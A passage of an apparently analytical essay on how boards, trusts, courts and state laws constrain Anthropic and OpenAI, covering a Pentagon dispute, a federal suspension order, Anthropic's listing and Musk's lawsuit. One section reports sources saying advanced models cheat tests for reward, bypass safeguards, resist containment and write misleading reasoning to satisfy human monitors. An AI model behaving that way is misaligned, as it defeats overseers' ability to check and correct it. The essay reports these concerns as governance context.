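This is the best evidence that Anthropic will accept a large loss for a principle, and it came in the same month the company dropped its promise to pause. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* suggests that the difference arose because customers and investors can see a company refuse a contract, and some will reward it, but they cannot see it postpone a training run. The essay notes that SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, had cut Anthropic's score twice by October 2025, apparently without discouraging investors in 2026.

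It is unclear which body decided to refuse. Executives can normally turn down a customer without asking the board, but directors would probably discuss a dispute that put billions of dollars at risk. Even if they did, they may only have supported a position Amodei had already taken.

The government's next intervention left Anthropic far less choice. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department used its export authority to bar all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 or Mythos. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide within hours. It restored them on 1 July.

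Anthropic's directors could have supported a legal challenge like the one the company had brought in the Pentagon dispute, but neither they nor the trustees could have lawfully kept the models available to everyone in the meantime. Executives had only hours to respond, so they probably decided how to comply and told the board what they were doing.

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest owners but has no vote for its directors. It helped bring about the withdrawal of Anthropic's most powerful products without using its rights as an investor. Its chief executive took a report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, to the White House, and at least five other companies also raised concerns with senior officials within a day. Amazon sells Claude to its own customers and stood to lose money from the suspension, so a commercial motive is less likely.

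Outsiders can't judge whether the order was justified. The White House called the jailbreak "very serious" but classified its evidence. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who reviewed the public technical account, thought that the model was working as intended and that other public models could do the same.

The government issued the order after the models were on sale, and it relied on officials' reading of a law that Congress had not written for AI safety. A board or trust could act before a release, under rules the company had accepted in advance, so the government's power to stop AI companies does not make internal restraints unnecessary.

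### Employees who doubt that the models are safe to release

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI described a more serious conflict. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and that were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees reportedly no longer believe these models can be released safely.

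Mills's sources described two technical problems. First, companies train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward, even if that means bypassing a safeguard. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced models now show less of it, and some have written misleading reasoning that would satisfy a human monitor.

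Some of the people Mills interviewed thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees who understood the possible consequences of releasing the models feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to do more security work.

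Two dozen anonymous sources cannot establish what most employees at either company think, and worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. But the companies' leaders have publicly expressed some of the same concerns. Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe", and Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development.

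If the companies respond by keeping their best models for themselves, their boards may have less control. It is unclear whether OpenAI's committee has any say over a model that the company uses only for its own research. Anthropic's policy covers internal models that pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. At a minimum, this includes any model it uses for large-scale research without human involvement. Once Anthropic decides that a model meets this test, it has 30 days to publish a discussion of the risks, and employees may have been using the model for weeks by then.

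Anthropic's employees can reach the directors without going through Amodei. They can report suspected violations of the policy anonymously, and the company must promptly tell the board if it confirms one that involves a material safety risk. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director must receive it. Directors learn most of what they know from executives, so these reports help, but only if the policy forbids what the employees are worried about. An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to train can't report a violation if the policy allows the training.

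### Where a board made a difference

The table sorts these decisions by what is known about the part played by a board, a board committee or the trust.

| Part played | Decision | Money or competition at stake | Evidence about who decided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed the outcome | OpenAI delays releases twice at its safety committee's request | Earlier sales | Kolter's testimony |
| Approved a proposal by executives | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Keeping up with competitors | The policy's rule on amendments |
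| Approved a proposal by executives | Anthropic lets the trust request outside reviews | Little, apart from closer scrutiny | The policy's rule on amendments |
| Unclear | Anthropic limits access to Mythos | Sales to the general public | The policy, which leaves releases to executives |
| Unclear | Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | A $200 million contract and possibly billions more | Accounts of the dispute that refer only to the company |
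| Unclear | Anthropic suspends two models after a federal order | Sales of its two most powerful models | The speed of its response, which suggests executives |
| Unclear | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | An October launch | Statements by its head of safety systems |
| Unclear | Anthropic delays training a model | Faster progress | A statement by its spokesperson |

A board can influence executives without leaving any public trace, so the long list of unclear cases is not strong evidence that boards do nothing. Suppose OpenAI's executives plan ten releases and the safety committee would object to three of them. If the executives foresee this and postpone those three, the committee has changed three decisions without halting a release, and the public sees only that management was careful.

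But the public would see the same thing if the executives had postponed the three models for their own reasons and the committee had read nothing. GPT-6.1 Astra could fit either description. A yearly count of the releases the committee reviewed and the changes it required would help, although it would miss objections that executives had anticipated.

None of the decisions in the table is known to have involved directors or trustees overruling a chief executive who wanted to go ahead. Employees at these companies often talk to journalists, so a confrontation over a major release would be hard to keep secret, and there have probably been few. Executives and boards may mostly agree, or boards may avoid fights because they expect to lose, as OpenAI's directors lost in 2023.

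### What a public listing changes

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave it many new shareholders who cannot outvote its founders or its trust. Anthropic disclosed its "novel capital and corporate governance structure" and its directors' duty to balance competing interests on the first page of its S-1, and included a section on the risks this structure creates for investors.

Such warnings give a cautious board some legal protection. If Anthropic delayed a model and its stock fell, stockholders might sue, claiming the company had misled them about its priorities. That claim would be harder to make if the company had warned them of the possibility before they bought.

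The S-1 may also have given investors reason to expect few costly delays. Mowshowitz thinks it plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. On his reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too, and it expects to lose to competitors unless it can use AI to speed up the development of better AI. In June, three days after it confidentially filed to go public, Anthropic had published a paper recommending that the world preserve the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. These positions are consistent if the pause applies to everyone, but they would make it hard for Anthropic's board to stop development alone.

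Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, discussed the S-1 in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), a podcast episode about what could make a commitment to safety last when it clashes sharply with profit. His earlier work with Lucian Bebchuk emphasized the incentives that elections and pay give directors. The listing does not change who elects the trust's four directors. But executives and employees can now see every day what their stock is worth, and a delay that lowers the price immediately costs them money.

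Anthropic's chief executive, who owns a lot of stock, and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on most releases. The trustees, who own no stock, usually hear about it later. A stock market listing therefore puts the most pressure on the people who decide and the least on the trustees, whom Anthropic chose for their independence. Requiring the trustees' approval for the riskiest releases, whatever argument executives use to justify them, would reduce this problem.

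Public investors also expect very fast growth. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites an estimate by the data firm PitchBook that Anthropic would need between $345 billion and $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify its May valuation of $965 billion. A six-month delay to an important model would show up in two quarterly reports, and analysts would ask Amodei about it. An activist investor could campaign against the delay, but would lose any vote in which the founders stayed united. Index funds must buy every stock in their index, and they can vote on matters such as executive pay but not on whether to train a model.

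OpenAI could face this pressure before it goes public, because investors can demand changes as a condition of buying shares. A critic of its structure told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement, should the structure make it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. Altman has put off an offering until at least 2027, so this hasn't been tested.

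A stock market listing can also make a board's disagreements easier to see. If a director of an American public company resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, and its executives know this, the company must disclose the resignation within four business days and describe the disagreement. Anthropic was still private when Jay Kreps left its board in May 2026, so it had no such obligation. A trust-elected director who resigns in protest over a release can now expect investors, employees and regulators to learn why within a week.

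## Who can enforce a lab's public mission?

If the directors of OpenAI Group or Anthropic neglected their company's public purpose, members of the public could not sue them. Only stockholders can enforce the directors' duty to balance interests. State attorneys general can also act at OpenAI, because a charity controls it, but they have no comparable role at Anthropic.

### What Delaware asks of directors

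The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* both creates and limits the balancing duty. Directors owe no duty to someone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Someone harmed by a model might still sue the company under ordinary liability law, but could not sue the directors for giving the public too little weight.

The law also protects directors from stockholder lawsuits. It treats a balancing decision as proper if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Suppose a board releases a model after reading a risk report and questioning the safety team. Most outside experts think the release is reckless, but a few respected ones favor it. A stockholder who sued would almost certainly lose. The case would be stronger if the directors had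 never asked about the risk.

Owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing decisions. Without a conflict, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Delaware companies can exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, so a stockholder who wins might get a court order but no money from the directors.

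### Who owns enough stock to sue

Stockholders who want to enforce the balancing duty must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed, stock worth $2 million is enough.

OpenAI is unlisted, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) put its value at $852 billion, so a 2% stake would be worth about $17 billion. Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation both own far more than 2%. The Foundation has the best reason to sue over the mission, but nine of its eleven directors also sit on the board it would be suing.

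Anthropic's listing made it much easier for shareholders to sue. Before the listing, a group needed to own 2% of the company, which was worth about $19 billion at the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Now it needs only $2 million of stock, or about 24,000 shares at the offering price, which a charity or a few former employees could own. The Long-Term Benefit Trust may not qualify by itself, because its one share has no claim on profits and does not trade.

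Stockholders also get more information than the public does. A public benefit corporation must report to them on its public benefit at least every two years, but it must publish the report only if its charter or bylaws require it. OpenAI Group has separately agreed to report publicly every year.

### The first ruling on a sale of control

In July 2026 a Delaware court considered how these rules apply when a public benefit corporation changes hands. MPower Financing, a student lender, had accepted $20 million in rescue financing that raised two lenders' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, according to *Chancery Dismisses Stockholder Challenge to PBC Change-of-Control Financing* (2026) by Morris Nichols, a law firm that represented one of the two lenders. Minority stockholders sued, arguing that the directors should have searched harder for a better deal.

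When directors of an ordinary company sell control of it, they must seek the best price for stockholders. In *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management L.P.* (2026), the Delaware Court of Chancery rejected that duty for public benefit corporations because it would require their directors to disregard the other interests they must balance.

The stockholders also argued that nothing in the record showed any balancing. The judge answered that they had to allege specific facts showing a failure, and could have demanded the company's records before suing. Their complaint concerned only the price and did not claim that the directors had failed to inform themselves about the public or the people affected. He dismissed the case, but left open whether courts should check that directors balanced interests reasonably in a sale of control.

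Suppose one company bids $900 billion for an AI lab, and another with a much better safety record bids $850 billion. The ruling lets the lab's directors take the lower bid. But they could also take the higher one and give safety little weight, as long as they were informed and had no conflict of interest.

MPower's stockholders wanted a better deal for themselves, and lawsuits over a neglected public purpose are rare. The law firm Akerman now advises boards to record in their minutes how they balanced different interests. Such minutes would help directors defend themselves, but would also give stockholders a record to inspect. A board that kept no record despite such advice would find it harder to justify its decisions.

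### Attorneys general and OpenAI's charity

A charity has no stockholders, so the law relies mainly on state attorneys general to hold its directors to its mission. The Delaware Department of Justice says the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine OpenAI's restructuring, which few private plaintiffs could afford to do.

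An attorney general has the most influence before a deal closes, when the company wants an assurance that the state won't object. Now that OpenAI has completed its restructuring, it would be up to California and Delaware to act if the company broke a commitment, for instance by releasing a model that its safety committee had halted. They could demand an explanation and then ask a court to order compliance. California's attorney general can also seek damages for the misuse of charitable assets. Members of the public can bring such a case on the state's behalf only with the attorney general's permission.

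Attorneys general supervise OpenAI Group through the Foundation and the commitments OpenAI made. If the company released a dangerous model without breaking a commitment, an attorney general who wanted to intervene would probably have to show that the Foundation's directors had neglected their duties.

State officials also have aims other than enforcing a lab's mission. Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* notes that California obtained OpenAI's commitment to keep operating in the state. An official who wants a large employer to stay has some reason not to press it too hard. The states could also agree to loosen the terms. Jesse Fried thinks OpenAI may ask them to, and he told Gioino that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants."

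### Who can sue Anthropic's trustees

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can sue, so its creator must name someone else to enforce it, and a court will name someone if the creator doesn't. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Anthropic's trust agreement gave the right to enforce it to the company and to groups of stockholders who had owned a large enough stake for long enough. They did not mention any public official with that right.

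An attorney general might argue that the trust is really charitable because its purpose is to benefit humanity. But this argument is difficult to make because the trustees must also ensure that Anthropic combines that purpose with the pursuit of profit.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, calls it curious that enforcement against Anthropic's trustees was left to the company and its stockholders. Stockholders might sue trustees who harm the company, but presumably not trustees who allow unsafe and profitable decisions. The company is no better placed, because its board would have to approve a lawsuit and the trustees elect most of the board. Anthropic has changed much of its governance since 2023, but any rule that leaves enforcement to the company and its stockholders has this weakness.

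The trustees have better tools. They can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, and the company can refuse only for certain reasons, such as protecting confidential customer information. A trustee who suspected that directors were neglecting safety could investigate and then ask the other trustees to replace those directors, which would probably be quicker than a lawsuit.

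| Who neglects the mission | Who can go to court | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Group's directors | Stockholders with 2% of the shares | The size of the stake and the protection for directors' judgment |
| The Foundation's directors | Attorneys general, fellow directors and perhaps donors | Officials may choose not to act |
| Anthropic's directors | Stockholders with $2 million of stock | The protection for directors' judgment |
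| Anthropic's trustees | The company and some long-term stockholders, under the 2023 terms | Those who can sue may profit from the neglect |

### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Elon Musk tested whether a donor could enforce OpenAI's mission. He had given OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In September 2017 he told his co-founders that he would stop funding it unless they committed to keeping it a nonprofit, and Sam Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about that structure. Two months later Greg Brockman wrote in his private notes that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie", referring to a for-profit company with a social purpose. After creating its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, OpenAI moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property there. The US District Court for the Northern District of California recounts this history in its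 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Musk sued in August 2024. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring immediately, but she indicated that the case would depend on whether his gifts had created a charitable trust (Fortune (2025)). Of his original 26 claims, four remained against OpenAI and its founders by April 2026, according to OpenAI (2026). He dropped the fraud claims just before the trial (AI Law Wiki, *Musk v Altman et al*). That left his claims of breach of charitable trust (that OpenAI had used his gifts for the wrong purpose) and unjust enrichment (that the defendants had unfairly kept a benefit).

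OpenAI argued that Musk, as a donor, had no right to sue to enforce a charitable trust. Until 1964 only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. The state's supreme court then let trustees and others with a special interest sue, partly because leaving enforcement to one official was difficult in practice. In 2005 another California court allowed a donor to sue over claims that UCLA had failed to appoint anyone qualified to a professorship the donor had funded. Gonzalez Rogers decided that Musk could sue too, even though he had donated through intermediaries.

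Musk also had to show that a trust existed. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create one, but a gift for a specific purpose can. Musk said he had given on the conditions that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and share its technology openly. Michigan Public (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer told the jury the money came without conditions.

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whether his allegations were right, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Jurors thought he had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, three years before he filed the case, according to Swift and Miller's *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (2026). Musk said he had not understood its full extent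 until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. But Altman had sent him plans for the for-profit subsidiary in 2018 and 2019, and in 2020 Musk had written publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

The jury's verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). According to Fortune (2026), the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult. Appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact.

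Musk asked for far more than the attorneys general obtained. If he had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to dismantle the for-profit company.

The result leaves open whether OpenAI betrayed its charity, but it shows why gradual change is hard to challenge in court. A donor may not think the first small step is worth a lawsuit, and by the time later steps make the direction clear, the deadline for suing over the first may have passed. Musk could afford a long case, and he also owned a competitor, which OpenAI's lawyers said was his real motive. A donor without his money or a competing company might never have sued. Few others could bring the same claim now, because OpenAI has relied mainly on investors since 2019 and Anthropic never raised its money as a charity.

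### Do profit interests gradually take over?

Hart and Zingales, who proposed letting stockholders vote on company policy, call public companies' tendency to shed their social commitments "amoral drift." Suppose a bidder offers $110 a share for a company trading at $100 and plans to profit by cutting its safety work. A stockholder with 100 shares might be willing to give up the $1,000 gain to prevent this. But if a million others own stock, her decision will almost certainly not affect the outcome, so she sells. Directors who foresee this may cut the safety work themselves to keep bidders away.

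Anthropic's trust and founders protect it from a takeover bid, and the OpenAI Foundation protects OpenAI. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the labs have guarded against the wrong people. It points instead to employees and suppliers with large equity stakes, whom it calls "superstakeholders" because they want the company's value to rise and can cripple it by withdrawing their work or computers.

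Equity changes how much risk employees will accept. Suppose a strategy has an even chance of tripling a lab's value or bankrupting it. An employee who receives only a salary gains nothing if it succeeds and loses a job if it fails. For an employee with $2 million of stock, the strategy raises the expected value of that stock to $3 million.

The chapter considers giving employees more shares if the lab meets safety goals. Someone would have to measure safety, and the chapter suggests that a body like Anthropic's trust could do it. But stock that employees receive after three years won't reflect a danger that appears after ten. Another idea is for labs to sell bonds that they need not repay if they keep their social commitments, and use the money to pay staff and suppliers in cash. Few investors would buy such bonds on the scale a frontier lab needs.

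This argument fits well with the reversal of Altman's dismissal in 2023 and with Anthropic's later decision to give employees a formal role in overruling its trust. It fits less well with reports that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for more caution in November 2026, even though many own stock, and with Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms at great cost.

Anthropic's founders expected safety and profit to support each other, and a lab may lose business if customers consider it unsafe. But that risk gives the lab little reason to protect strangers from harm its customers never notice.

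The claim of amoral drift is hard to disprove if every commercial decision counts as an example. A better test is whether labs abandon commitments that become expensive, and whether anything makes them reverse course. When the chapter appeared, OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control. It changed course in May 2025 after the two attorneys general intervened. Commercial pressure therefore seems real but resistible, and the clearest case of a lab reversing course involved outsiders with legal power. At Musk's trial, OpenAI's lawyer defended the Foundation by citing both officials' supervision (KTVU).

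### What state safety laws add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates companies that develop frontier models, whatever their legal form. Its main requirements apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

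| Requirement | What a board may learn | What the company must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published safety framework (SB 53) | How executives say they will manage catastrophic risks | Follow the framework while it is in force |
| Incident reports (SB 53) | Little directly, because the reports go to the state | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection (SB 53) | Employees' warnings, at least every quarter | Provide an anonymous channel and not retaliate against protected employees |
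| Independent audits (SB 315) | An outsider's assessment | Undergo an audit every year |

The duty to follow a published framework comes closest to binding a board's decisions about models. If a company promised in its framework to pause under certain conditions, breaking that promise would be illegal. But the company could remove the promise first, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law may therefore encourage companies to promise less.

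California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic earned that much about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026, so the fine alone would hardly deter it. A public accusation that it had broken its own safety rules could cost it much more in lost customers.

The whistleblower rules mainly help information reach the board, and they cover dangers that Anthropic's internal channel for policy violations may miss. SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks when they report concerns to the company or the attorney general. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no rule.

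Audits would give directors reports that executives did not write. But a lab may release several models between yearly audits, so an auditor might find a weakness in a model only after it is on sale. Directors who wanted to use the findings to delay the next model would still need enough votes on the board.
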